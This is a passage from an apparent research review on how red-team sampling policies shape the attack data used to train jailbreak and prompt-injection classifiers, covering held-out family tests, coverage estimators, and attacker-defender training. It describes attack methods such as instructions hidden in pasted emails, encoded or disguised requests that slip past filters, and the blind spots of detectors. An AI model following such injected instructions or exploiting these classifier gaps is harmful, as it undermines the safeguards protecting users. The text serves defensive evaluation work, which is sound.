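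Retraining is the most natural explanation for the disagreement, because it would have pushed workers towards new tricks, just as retraining a target pushes a red team towards other attacks. But the two studies also differ in their tasks and tests, so they don't prove that more rounds alone would have reversed Kaushik and colleagues' result. The tricks that fool a model reading ordinary sentences may also be more alike than attack families are. For example, a model that learns not to rely on matching words may improve on almost every question, but learning to decode disguised text won't help a classifier detect a harmful request spread over several messages.

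### A gap that no list of families would show

A recent case from Anthropic concerns how injections arrive rather than how they are worded. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, or better on all of the card's prompt-injection evaluations. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also describes it as more resistant to prompt injection. But the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own messages. For example, a user might copy an email into the chat and ask for a summary without noticing an instruction inside it.

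Damianakis and Psounis, citing the system card, link this weakness to training. Early versions of Claude Opus 5.5 that had learned to recognise injections in tool results became more likely to follow instructions in pasted text. In *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), Digital Matters examines the relevant section of the card and reports that the model resists such instructions less well than Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, another Anthropic model, but it found no figure for the difference. The problem was large enough that Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists it among the behaviours developers may encounter and suggests labelling pasted text as pasted.

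If every malicious instruction in the training data arrives in a tool result and every legitimate one in the user's message, the model may learn to tell them apart by position. It would then distrust tool results, and perhaps trust user messages more than before. This shortcut fails on pasted text, which puts someone else's words in the user's message. The explanation is a guess, but it fits the results, in which resistance improved for attacks in tool results and fell for attacks in pasted text.

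The same injection can arrive either way, so counting attack families would not reveal the gap in the training data. The case is strong evidence that an omission in the data can leave a model worse than it was, as in Ye and colleagues' anomaly detectors. It is only weak evidence about adaptive collection, since developers may have concentrated on tool results simply because agents read so many of them, not because any search led them there.

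Damianakis and Psounis report that Google DeepMind hardens Gemini with many different kinds of attack, since a model that has practised only on hand-written examples may stay vulnerable to the rest. Shi and colleagues add that no one can list every possible attack, so training improves resilience to known attacks but can't establish that a model is robust. Training on varied attacks is sensible if broadening the data takes little extra work. Experiments still need to measure how much breadth helps and how much searching for successful attacks reduces that benefit.

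### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies only the sampling policy. Damianakis and Psounis come close, since their sweep and their rewriting policy use the same attack engine, but they don't train a defender on the resulting attacks. They leave a comparison with equal training budgets and unseen adaptive attacks to future work.

A direct test would compare sampling policies using the same target model, attacker, classifier and set of harmless examples. With twelve attack families, for example, researchers could reserve two for testing and give each of three policies 5,000 attempts with the other ten.

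| Policy | How it picks the next family | Attempts guaranteed to each family |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Highest success rate so far, after one try of each | 1 |
| Exploration floor | Random 20% of the time, otherwise greedy | About 100 |
| Random | Random every time | About 500 |

Researchers would then train a separate version of the classifier on each collection and set the thresholds so that all versions flag the same share of harmless texts. Otherwise, a version that flags more texts of every kind would seem to have learned more about attacks.

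The test needs two miss rates. The first, averaged over the ten available families with equal weight, measures tunnel-vision bias, which is weakness on families that the greedy policy could have tried but did not. The second, measured on the two reserved families, shows whether broad collection also helps against attacks that no policy could use. A classifier could do badly on the first and no worse than its rivals on the second if a few examples of a family are enough to learn that family but don't help with others. Rotating the reserved pair would keep the result from depending on one unusually easy or difficult family.

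Researchers would have to keep the two reserved families out of the training data, since the attacker could rediscover one, as RL-Hammer did. Someone who does not know which policy produced each attack should label all the training attacks by family and remove any that belong to the reserved pair.

It is also debatable whether an equal budget should mean equal numbers of attempts or equal numbers of training attacks. Three policies with 5,000 attempts each will collect different numbers of successful attacks, and the greedy policy will usually collect the most. Training on everything each policy finds shows which policy makes the best use of the attempts, while training on samples of the same size isolates the effect of the mix of attacks. Greedy collection could produce the best classifier under the first method but not under the second.

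The researchers should also train one version on all attempts and another on successes only. If an attack family defeats the target 5% of the time, the exploration floor guarantees about 100 attempts with it, which produce only about five successes, while random choice yields about 25 successes. If the classifier learns well from all 100 attempts but badly from the five successes, discarding failures is doing more harm than the search, and keeping them would be easier than changing the search policy.

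One campaign per policy would not be enough. In the two-family example of lock-out, greedy search permanently dropped the better family in about a quarter of campaigns. If a similar failure occurs at that rate here, there is a 42% chance that none of three campaigns would show it, and about a 6% chance that none of ten would. More test attacks would also make the measured miss rates more precise. A miss rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way with 40 attacks from a family, and about 4.5 points with 400.

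Ten campaigns for each of the three policies would take 150,000 attempts, which is feasible. The largest run by Damianakis and Psounis made 305,400 calls to its target in 96 GPU-hours, so at the same rate the attempts would take about 47 GPU-hours. They have released their attacks, so a developer could begin by training a classifier on equal samples from the sweep and from the rewriting policy, leaving out one of their six classes each time. That pilot would need no new attacks, but it would cover only one taxonomy and one run.

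The experiment should include at least two classifiers, a small one that relies mainly on wording and a large one built on a modern language model. If greedy collection weakens only the small classifier, the attacks are too uneven to train it well, but the large one's pretraining makes up for the gaps. If each classifier performs equally well whichever policy supplied the data, the claim that classifiers inherit narrowness fails for this set of families, even if the collections are lopsided. A fourth condition, in which the developer retrains the target after every 1,000 attempts, would show whether the advantage Wallace and colleagues found for repeated rounds extends to a classifier that is not itself under attack.

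## Why tests built from the same attacks overstate a classifier

Developers usually test a classifier on a random part of their data, often a fifth, and train it on the rest, so both parts have about the same mix of attack families. A family with 100 of 10,000 attacks supplies about 20 of the 2,000 test attacks, so missing all 20 lowers the classifier's detection rate by only one percentage point. Such a test would have made the classifier in the five-family example look far better than it was in deployment.

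Random splitting also puts near-copies of the same attack in both the training and test sets. If a red-teamer wrote five versions of each attack and the developer randomly sets aside a fifth of the data for testing, about 99.8% of test attacks will have at least one sibling in the training set. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, avoids this by keeping all paraphrases and disguised versions of an example in the same set. This stops a classifier from passing by memorising near-copies, but the test still can't cover attack families missing from the whole collection. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, notes that the split determines which form of generalisation a test measures. A random split fairly measures how well a classifier recognises more attacks from the same source.

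### Leaving out a whole data set

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much the choice of split matters. He trained probes on 18 public data sets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, he trained a probe on all the data sets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each. (He merged two similar sets, which made 17 rounds.)

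He compared the results by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model the probe reads | AUC, ordinary split | AUC, data set left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
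| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

An AUC of 0.996 means the probe misranks 4 in every 1,000 pairs. At 0.912, it misranks 88, which is 22 times as many.

Some of this drop may come from pooling, because the figures for left-out data sets combine scores from 17 separately trained probes. A score of 0.6 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.6 from another, and Fomin notes that the best threshold varied widely between rounds. But a developer has to set a threshold before new attacks arrive, so scores that shift on unfamiliar data are also a problem in deployment.

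The gap also varied greatly between data sets. Six of them had official test portions, which allowed a comparison of accuracy. On one, the Llama probe scored 97.9% on the official test portion and 96.7% when the whole set was left out of training. On another, its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. The two figures for each set come from different samples, so small differences mean little, but this drop of about 25 points is large.

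Six of the data sets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless texts, so a probe could often classify a text correctly by recognising which data set it came from. A simple classifier identified the source from the same internal activity 89% of the time. This shortcut cannot explain the whole gap, which still averaged 12.5 points on five data sets that mixed attacks with harmless texts. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, and none raised accuracy on left-out data by more than 0.7 points.

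Another of his tests bears more directly on neglected attack families. He left out all the data sets of one kind at once and compared the probe's accuracy with its accuracy when he left out only one data set.

| Kind of text | One data set left out | Whole kind left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Injections in outside material | 62.3% | 61.6% |

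Having a second data set of the same kind helped a great deal for plain harmful requests but made almost no difference for jailbreaks and injections. Accuracy on one injection data set even rose by 9.9 points when the other two were removed from training. Similarly, some of Ye and colleagues' anomaly detectors did better without extra anomalies.

These results don't fit tunnel-vision bias neatly. If missing kinds of attack were the main problem, leaving out a whole kind should have reduced performance much more than leaving out one data set. Most of the loss on jailbreaks and injections seems to come from format, style and other features of each source. A developer could cover every attack family and still have this problem if all the examples came from one red team using one template. However, Fomin's categories are much broader than attack families, and two jailbreak data sets may share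 few families.

### New prompts and finished products

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten existing safety classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, most of which placed a harmful request in a plausible professional setting. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones, behind four other models. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

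Harmless prompts make up about 38% of the public set and 7% of the new one, so the raw accuracies are not quite comparable. Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the public attacks and about a third of the new ones, so it did perform worse on the new attacks. Granite Guardian caught about half of the attacks in both sets. It did better on harmless prompts, so their smaller share in the new set could explain its entire 6.5-point loss in accuracy. It is still a poor example for developers to follow, because a classifier that misses half of familiar attacks has less room to get worse on unfamiliar ones.

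With 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, far too small to explain a 57-point fall. The cause of the fall is less clear. Young wrote the new prompts to test sophisticated attacks, so they may be more difficult, and a classifier trained on an even mix of attack families might also have missed many of them.

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, by researchers at the French organisation CeSIA, describes the BELLS benchmark, which asks harmful and harmless questions both plainly and inside jailbreaks. This shows whether a detector is responding to the harm or to the jailbreak. In tests in early 2025, most of the specialised detectors recognised harmful questions only when they came inside a jailbreak. They also flagged harmless questions in jailbreak form, including a request for a hot chocolate recipe. On an ordinary test that pairs jailbreaks with plain harmless questions,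 a detector could get a perfect score just by flagging every jailbreak.

One detector, LLM Guard, did well against jailbreaks written by another AI model but caught none of the questions written in two simple encodings. This is consistent with tunnel-vision bias from a narrow collection of training attacks, but the model may also be unable to decode the text. CeSIA's researchers could not tell which, because they did not know which attacks the vendor had used for training or how it had chosen them. General-purpose language models, asked to classify each prompt as harmful or benign, did better overall than the specialised products. They had not been built from a red-team collection, which supports the argument that broad pretraining can make up for gaps in attack data.

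A larger underlying model is not enough to make a simple classifier catch unfamiliar attacks. Wang and colleagues, whose probes learned style as a stand-in for harm, tested models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and found no steady improvement with size. Probes on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma caught fewer harmful requests from unfamiliar collections than probes on the 4-billion-parameter version. The choice of harmful training data mattered more. With the same harmless examples, every model's probe caught more after training on one harmful collection than on the other, often several times as many. On one unfamiliar collection, the largest model's probe caught 36.2% of harmful requests after training on the better collection and 6.9% after training on the other. The two training collections differ in many ways, so this does not show that variety caused the difference.

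### Other reasons for a fall in scores

A classifier may have seen the test prompts before. This contamination inflates its score on that test but not on a new one. *GuardNet* (2026) gives an apparent example from ProtectAI's prompt-injection detector. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, was a perfect 1 on a test that overlapped with public data. On 200 prompts from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, its F1 was 0, meaning it caught no attacks.

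That zero could also reflect a difference in what counts as an attack. JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are mostly plain requests, and Fomin found that the detector flagged 0% of plain harmful requests, but 74% of jailbreaks and every attempt to extract a secret password. It was built to detect injections and probably does not classify a plain request for something dangerous as an attack. When two data sets use different definitions of an attack, a classifier that follows one definition will appear to fail on the other data set.

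None of these studies compares classifiers trained on attacks from different sampling policies, so they cannot show that searching for successful attacks caused the weaknesses. They are good evidence, though, that a classifier can score high on familiar data and still have a serious weakness.

### Good scores on unfamiliar attacks

Some classifiers do well on attacks they have not seen. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a detector whose harmful training examples are plain requests rather than jailbreaks, so it cannot inherit the biases of an attack collection. Its average AUC on six kinds of jailbreak was between 0.97 and 0.99 for each of three vision-language models. Replacing one source of harmful requests with another hardly changed the result.

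*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an even better result from leaving out one attack family at a time. Its detector caught 99.98% of attacks from the missing families with no false alarms. But all four families aim to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, so a detector that recognises this aim from three of them can easily catch the fourth. Four families is also a small sample. Even if they were selected at random, success on all four would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure on up to 53% of all families. Testing thousands of attacks from the same four families doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

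Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested ten jailbreak methods and found that at least one of six filters could detect nearly all of them. This finding is weaker because one filter, Meta's Prompt Guard, also flagged every harmless question in a separate test. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose reasoning model used as a filter, gave a stronger result. It usually let through fewer than 5% of jailbreak attempts, although it flagged 14% of harmless questions on similar topics.

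Checking the target's replies also helped. One method, which disguises requests as programming tasks, succeeded against GPT-4o 71% of the time. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged only 10% of the disguised prompts but 59% of the replies. Llama Guard flagged 39% of the prompts and 85% of the replies. So a filter can miss many attacks of one kind at the input and still stop much of the harm at the output. Xin and colleagues used published attacks that mostly weren't designed to get past filters, so their results may not hold for attackers who know a filter is there.

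### Holding out whole families

A held-out family test leaves every attack from one family out of training, then measures how many of those attacks the classifier misses. The developer also has to remove attacks that combine that family with others from the training data, and should take the test attacks from a different source than the training attacks. According to Fomin, the evaluation of TaskTracker, an earlier detector, left types of attack out of training but drew the training and test examples from the same data sets. The detector could still have benefited from features of those data sets.

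The requests inside the attacks need to vary too. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), an evaluation of jailbreak detectors on twelve families of attack, found that all the published examples of one family contained the same underlying request, so a detector could catch every one by recognising the subject. The researchers built a new version of that family with 850 different requests, and also tested the same requests without the jailbreak text. Comparing the two sets of results helps show whether a detector is recognising the attack method or the request.

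For the score to be useful, the developer should set the threshold in advance on harmless texts and report a miss rate for each family. The harmless texts should include some in the style of the missing family. Otherwise, as BELLS found, a classifier that flags everything unusual will appear to generalise well. In an extreme case from Fomin's tests, a detector from the company Deepset caught 99.8% of plain harmful requests but also flagged 82% of harmless texts.

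Held-out tests cover only attack families that someone has already described. To learn about other families, a developer needs data collected without selecting for successful attacks.

### A randomly drawn slice

If a family makes up a share p of all attacks, the probability that n random draws include at least one example is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a family makes up 1% of the attacks being sampled, 300 random draws have a 95% chance of including it at least once. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/p draws, where p is the family's share, so a family with a share of 0.1% needs about 3,000. These figures apply to one family at a time. If ten families each have a 1% share, the chance that 300 draws include all ten is only about 60%.

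Finding a family also takes far fewer examples than measuring how well a classifier performs on it. The 300 draws will contain about three examples of a 1% family, enough to show that the family exists but not to estimate how often the classifier misses it. The developer can then collect more examples of it for a separate test.

The draws must be random samples of attacks, which take a lot of work to collect when attacks are rare. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, finding 300 means checking about 300,000 messages. If the current classifier chooses which messages to check, the sample will lack the attacks it misses. Drawing at random from a list of known attack families takes less work, but the result then applies to the list, not to what real attackers do.

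### Estimating the share of unseen families

A random sample can also indicate how much it has missed. The Good-Turing estimator, which Barakat, in *Towards the absence of bugs*, credits to a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, is

share of attacks from unseen families ≈ n₁ / N,

where N is the number of attacks in the sample and n₁ is the number of families that appear exactly once. If six families appear once among 300 attacks, about 2% of further attacks should come from families that the sample does not contain. The idea is that families seen once were nearly missed, so a large number of them suggests that the sample missed many others.

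Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this and other methods from ecology to fuzzing, a form of software testing in which a program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs to find faults. One of these methods estimates the total number of kinds as

S + n₁² / (2n₂),

where S is the number seen so far and n₂ is the number seen exactly twice. A sample with 20 attack families, six seen once and three seen twice, gives an estimate of 26. This is best read as a lower bound, because very rare families may leave no trace in the sample.

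These estimates remain valid under a fixed sampling bias, but only for attacks sampled with the same bias. If a script always draws role-play attacks twice as often as others, Good-Turing still estimates the chance that the script's next attack will belong to a new family, but not the chance for attackers who choose attacks differently.

Adaptive collection is a more serious problem because the probabilities change during sampling. Suppose a team reuses every successful family it finds and records only successes. No family appears exactly once, so the estimated unseen share is zero, even if half of all real attacks belong to families the team never tried. If the team instead tries each known family once, the estimate is 100%, even if no families are left to find.

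Böhme saw a milder version of this in an experiment with AFL, a fuzzer that builds on inputs that have reached new parts of a program. After nearly six hours, the number of paths found seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000. Then AFL suddenly found many more, and the estimated share of paths covered dropped steeply. The estimate took about 12 hours to recover. Across six programs, the errors shrank as testing continued.

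Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially underestimate the remaining risk when the search is adaptive. An engineer who relied on them might stop a campaign that needed to run many times longer. The paper also proposes new estimators, but the problem remains open. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, set out a plan to compare estimates from an adaptive fuzzer with those from a purely random one.

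Sampling bias may be worse in red teaming than in fuzzing. The fuzzer AFL looks for new behaviour, so its sampling settles down as it runs out of discoveries. A red team that looks for successes can keep using the same family of attacks indefinitely, so collecting more attacks will not necessarily improve its estimate.

### Correcting estimates from adaptive records

Adaptively collected records are still useful for estimating how a known family performs if the team recorded each attack's propensity, the probability of choosing it at the time. In *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) simulate a trial of two equally good treatments. Each gets half of the patients at first, and then the one with the better results gets 90%. As in Nie and colleagues' theorem, the plain average for a treatment comes out too low. Dividing each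 result by its propensity removes this bias, but the estimates vary more when a treatment gets few patients, so the usual confidence intervals are unreliable.

Their solution starts from what statisticians call a doubly robust score. For a given attack family, let Y be 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, e the family's propensity on this trial, and m a prediction of the family's success rate from earlier trials. The score for the trial is

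m + (Y − m) / e if the team tried the family, and m if it did not.

Suppose the prediction is 30% and the propensity is 5%. A success scores 14.3, a failure −5.7, and a trial of some other family 0.3. If the true success rate is 40%, these scores average exactly 0.4 even though the prediction was wrong, because the propensity is known. A better prediction would make the scores less variable without changing their average.

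Scores as extreme as 14.3 make a simple average unstable, so Hadad and colleagues use a weighted average that counts low-propensity trials less. In one version, the weight is roughly proportional to the square root of the propensity, so a trial with a 1% propensity counts about a seventh as much as one with 50%. Under certain conditions, the estimate's distribution approaches a bell curve in large samples, so the usual confidence intervals work. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) extends such intervals to policies that take the circumstances of each trial into account, as long as some exploration continues.

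A developer can test a classifier instead of the target by running the classifier on the recorded attacks and setting Y to 1 for each attack it misses. The same calculation then estimates the classifier's miss rate for each family.

The method requires every propensity to be above zero, which rules out a greedy policy and is one reason to use an exploration floor. If a policy stops trying a family after a few attempts, no weighting can recover that family's true rate. The rate must also stay the same during the campaign, so records from before and after the target's retraining need separate analysis. An attacker model that gets better at a family partway through breaks the same assumption.

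Even when the requirements hold, neglected families remain hard to measure. YoungStatS's *Inference on Adaptively Collected Data*, a summary of the method, describes simulations with three arms and a floor that shrinks over time. In the first 1,000 trials, that floor guarantees each arm only about eight tries on average. Weighting made the estimates for the worst arm more precise, but that arm was still much harder to estimate than the best.

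When new attacks are easy to generate, a developer can avoid the need to correct for sampling bias by running a fixed number of fresh attacks from every known family. The correction is more valuable for records that would be expensive to collect again, such as those from a human campaign in which software randomly assigned each red-teamer a family and logged the probability of each assignment.

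## Collecting attacks so that neglected kinds are still sampled

A red team can keep a family of attacks in its data by reserving some attempts for it, whatever its record. If the team picks at random in 10% of 1,000 attempts and has two families to pick from, each family gets about 50 random attempts. More generally, if a campaign of N attempts makes a share ε of its choices at random among K families, each family can expect at least

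εN / K

attempts.

With few families, this exploration floor only slightly reduces the number of successful attacks. Suppose the search has already settled on family B from the lock-out example, which succeeds 60% of the time. Spending 50 attempts on family A, which succeeds 40% of the time, loses 10 successes out of 600. If the alternative succeeds only 10% of the time, the search loses 25. The floor prevents one unlucky try from permanently excluding a good family, and it lets the team measure A's success rate to within about 14 percentage points instead of guessing from a single result.

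The software should also log each attack's propensity, which in this example is 95% for the current favourite and 5% for the other family. The favourite can change during the campaign, so these numbers are hard to reconstruct afterwards. In a human campaign, software could assign a random family in one session out of ten and leave red-teamers free in the rest. A corrected estimate could use only the assigned sessions, because the propensities in the others would be unknown.

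When the list of families is long, each family gets few of the floor's attempts. 100 random attempts average about three for each of the 34 prompt-injection techniques in Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy, and less than one for each of its 132 sub-techniques. Families whose attacks rarely succeed also need more attempts. At a 5% success rate, it takes about 2,000 attempts to collect 100 successful examples. It therefore makes sense to base the size of the floor on how many examples the classifier needs from each family.

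### The price of a floor in tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs separate audits to catch people who underreport their tax and to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. Each year it audits about 15,000 returns drawn at random within groups of taxpayers, while its other audits concentrate on returns that look likely to contain large errors. It uses only the random audits to estimate unpaid tax from individual misreporting and to train the model that scores returns for risk. A red team that followed this example would train its classifier on a random sample of attacks and search separately for attacks that succeed.

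Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one sampler could do both jobs. They used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate a program choosing which returns to audit. In each simulated year, the program picked 600 returns from more than 10,000, received the results a year later and estimated the average underpayment. The table shows four of the policies they compared.

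| Policy | Unpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Audits that found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8 points | 36.5% |
| Greedy, with 10% random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5 points | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0 points | 37.6% |
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7 points | 53.1% |

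Choosing a tenth of the audits at random reduced the tax found by about 5%, a difference within the study's margin of uncertainty, and cut the average error of the estimate by almost two thirds. Some error remained because the estimate still came from a model fitted to all the audits, most of which the greedy rule had chosen. Using only the random audits removes this bias in theory, but with just 60 of them a year, the estimate's standard deviation rises to 37.4 points.

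Henderson and colleagues' own method, adaptive bin sampling, sorts tax returns into groups by predicted underpayment, picks a group with a probability that rises with the prediction, and then draws a return at random from that group. The probability of each draw is known, so an unbiased estimate is possible. The researchers can also set an exploration floor, which is a minimum probability for each group.

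Government agencies may need an estimate that they can prove is unbiased, and Henderson and colleagues consider anything less unacceptable for many public uses. A red team doesn't have to meet that standard and may care more about the typical size of the error. If we combine the average error with the standard deviation, the simplest remedy, the greedy policy with random audits, has the lowest typical error at about 10%, compared with 19% for the plain greedy policy and 31% for adaptive bin sampling.

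The greedy policy probably performed better in this study than it would in red-teaming. Tax returns change every year and the model's predictions were noisy, so the greedy rule explored a good deal by accident. A red team that keeps reusing one family of attacks doesn't get this accidental exploration. Deliberate exploration also does less harm in red-teaming. More than half of the random audits found nothing, and each of those put an honest taxpayer through an audit, whereas a failed attack on a test copy of a model harms no one. A red team can therefore set a higher floor than a tax agency can.

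### Attacks that a filter hides

A deployed classifier can create a gap in the data. If it blocks a message before the target model sees it, the developer never learns whether the target would have resisted, just as a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends the money. If the developer then trains the next classifier only on conversations that got past the current one, the training data will contain few of the attacks that the current classifier blocks best, and the new version may be worse at detecting them.

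Bounded exploration means accepting a random share of the cases that a classifier would normally reject, but only those close to its threshold, to limit the damage from a wrong decision. A safety team can get the same information without exposing users to anything by blocking the messages as usual and running copies against an isolated target. For example, if 2,000 blocked messages a month score just above the threshold, testing a random 5% of them produces 100 labelled cases, each representing 20 messages.

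The method provides no information about the other 8,000 messages, so it would not reveal a systematic error among messages that the classifier blocks with confidence. Since the isolated test harms nobody, the developer could also sample these messages at a lower rate, such as one per cent, which would add 80 cases. Sampling blocked messages cannot find attacks that the classifier misses, so the developer also needs a random sample of the messages it lets through.

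### Rewarding new strategies

An exploration floor ensures that listed families are sampled, but it does not push an attacker to try anything new within them. Some systems therefore reward variety directly. *Active Attacks* cites Rainbow Teaming, from 2024, as an example of quality-diversity search, which stores its results in a grid. The grid might cross ten kinds of harm with ten styles of attack, giving 100 cells that each hold the strongest attack found so far. The program adapts attacks from one cell to fit another, and stores the result only if the cell is empty or the new attack is stronger than the one already there. But someone has to choose the grid in advance, and a classifier may need far more than one attack per cell.

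An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can instead receive a bonus when the embedding of its new attack is far from the embeddings of earlier ones. *Active Attacks* compared several trained attackers, including one with such a bonus, which scored fairly well on embedding distance but concentrated on a few categories of harm. Any change that moves the embedding can increase the bonus, including easy ones such as the capital letters and irrelevant openings mentioned earlier.

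The study's replacement measure uses the categories of Llama Guard 2, a later version of Meta's safety classifier. The score is the share of all pairs of attacks in which the two fall into different categories. Rewording alone rarely raises this score. But because the categories describe the harm requested, such as hate or breaches of privacy, a collection could score highly while using a single method of attack. In the main experiments, Llama Guard 2 also supplied the attacker's reward, so any mistakes it made affected both the search for attacks and the measure of their variety.

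He and colleagues designed the reward in RETA to compare methods of attack, which embedding distance captures poorly. For each injection, a language model writes a short name and explanation of the strategy behind it. The program converts the explanation into an embedding and tries to rebuild that embedding from a dictionary of known strategies, using as few entries as possible. It passes the most important entries to a language-model judge, which rates from 1 to 5 how fully they explain the new strategy. The reward for variety is

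1 − (rating − 1) / 4.

A strategy that the dictionary explains completely earns 0, and one with a rating of 2 earns 0.75. Every 50 training steps, the program adds successful strategies with ratings of 1 or 2 to its archive and learns a new dictionary from it. Repeating one of those strategies then earns much less. Because the program can combine several dictionary entries, a simple mixture of two known strategies should not count as new either.

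This design has two weaknesses. First, the attacker earns the variety reward whether or not its injection works, but only successful strategies enter the archive. A strange injection that never works could therefore keep earning the reward indefinitely, although He and colleagues limit the problem by giving success more weight. Second, every successful injection enters the training set, with no cap per strategy, so the dataset may be lopsided even if the search explores widely.

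Scoring strategies this way also adds at least two language-model calls for each injection. He and colleagues kept each stage of training to 250 steps partly because of such overhead. Their experiments with and without the reward were small, so it is hard to say how much protection the extra calls add. Zymet and colleagues' cautious bandit is a sensible thing to try first, because it had far more successes than random choice with almost no loss of variety, and it needed only a setting that favoured exploration.

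### Making found attacks stop working

Retraining the target pushes an attacker to look for different attacks, even if nobody measures variety. *Active Attacks* added its version of this loop to a GFlowNet, a training method meant to produce attacks in proportion to their reward instead of settling on the best few. The researchers trained one copy of the target on attacks from the plain GFlowNet and another on attacks from the GFlowNet with retraining, then tried each method's attacks on the other method's target. The attacks found with retraining succeeded up to 31.28% of the time, while those found without it succeeded 0.07% of the time. The attacks found with retraining thus appear to cover nearly everything the plain method found and a good deal more.

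Retraining the target added 1 hour 18 minutes, or about 6%, to a run of 22 hours 34 minutes. Variety stopped increasing after about five rounds of retraining, so further rounds might not have helped much.

The attacks were also useful for training models other than the one they were found on. The researchers collected 1,024 attacks against a model with 1.5 billion parameters and used them to train nine other models, the largest with 70 billion. These models then resisted 97% to 99% of test attacks, compared with 56% to almost 100% when the training attacks came from the plain GFlowNet.

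The test attacks came from the six methods being compared, including *Active Attacks* itself. If all six counted equally, its own attacks could account for at most 17 points of any difference. The difference was larger than that for five of the nine models, so at least some of their improvement came from resisting the other methods' attacks. All of these models were hardened targets, though, and a separate classifier trained on the same attacks might benefit less.

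*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender and is updated in both roles throughout training. As attacker, it rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and as defender it answers the result. The attacker wins if it gets a harmful answer to a harmful request or a refusal of a harmless one. Rewarding these refusals produces harmless requests that look like attacks, which a classifier needs so that it doesn't learn to treat style as a sign of harm. The starting requests also set a rough minimum for how much each subject is sampled, because the attacker has to keep the original intent and cannot drop the subjects it finds difficult.

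The researchers offer a theoretical guarantee based on a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender can always refuse, which scores zero, so its score at equilibrium cannot be below zero. If some prompt still drew a harmful answer, with a negative score, the attacker could do better by switching to that prompt, so this would not be an equilibrium. At equilibrium, then, every answer is safe according to the scoring model. The proof does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and it does not rule out harmful answers that the scoring model mistakes for safe ones.

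Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more varied, by an embedding measure, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. On 14 safety benchmarks, Self-RedTeam reduced attack success by up to 95% in models that had already had safety training. The 95% figure is the best case, but the tests included attacks other than those Self-RedTeam generated.

Later experiments suggest that training the attacker and defender together may only slow the narrowing of attacks. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) ran three campaigns using separate attacker and defender models instead of Self-RedTeam. Each campaign updated the attacker 24 times and the defender 12 times. Tava measured the average distance between attacks for the same request, as a percentage of the untrained attacker's average. In two campaigns this percentage first rose, to 141% and 166%, but by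 the end it had fallen to between 61% and 63% in all three.

Tava's follow-up study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), compared a defender that kept learning with one that stayed fixed. After 12 updates, the attacker facing the learning defender kept 89% of its original variety, while the one facing the fixed defender kept only 50%. This agrees with Self-RedTeam's result, since an attacker can lose variety during training and still end up more varied than one trained against a fixed target. The size of the gap is uncertain because Tava ran each version once. In the three earlier campaigns, which also used a learning defender, variety fell below 75% at some point in the first 12 updates.

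Tava traces the narrowing to a reward that counts only success. Attacks most similar to an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those most similar to an earlier failure. This advantage remained after the defender was retrained, so the attacker still gained by copying past successes. The first study's success rates suggest the same problem. In a typical campaign, about 4% of attacks succeeded against the current defender during the first three updates and about 40% during the last three. Each defender update used at most 64 successful attacks, which may have been too few to fix the weaknesses the attacker was exploiting. If so, the experiments are better evidence against weak retraining than against retraining in general, though neither study tested stronger retraining or a reward for variety.

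### Many defenders at once

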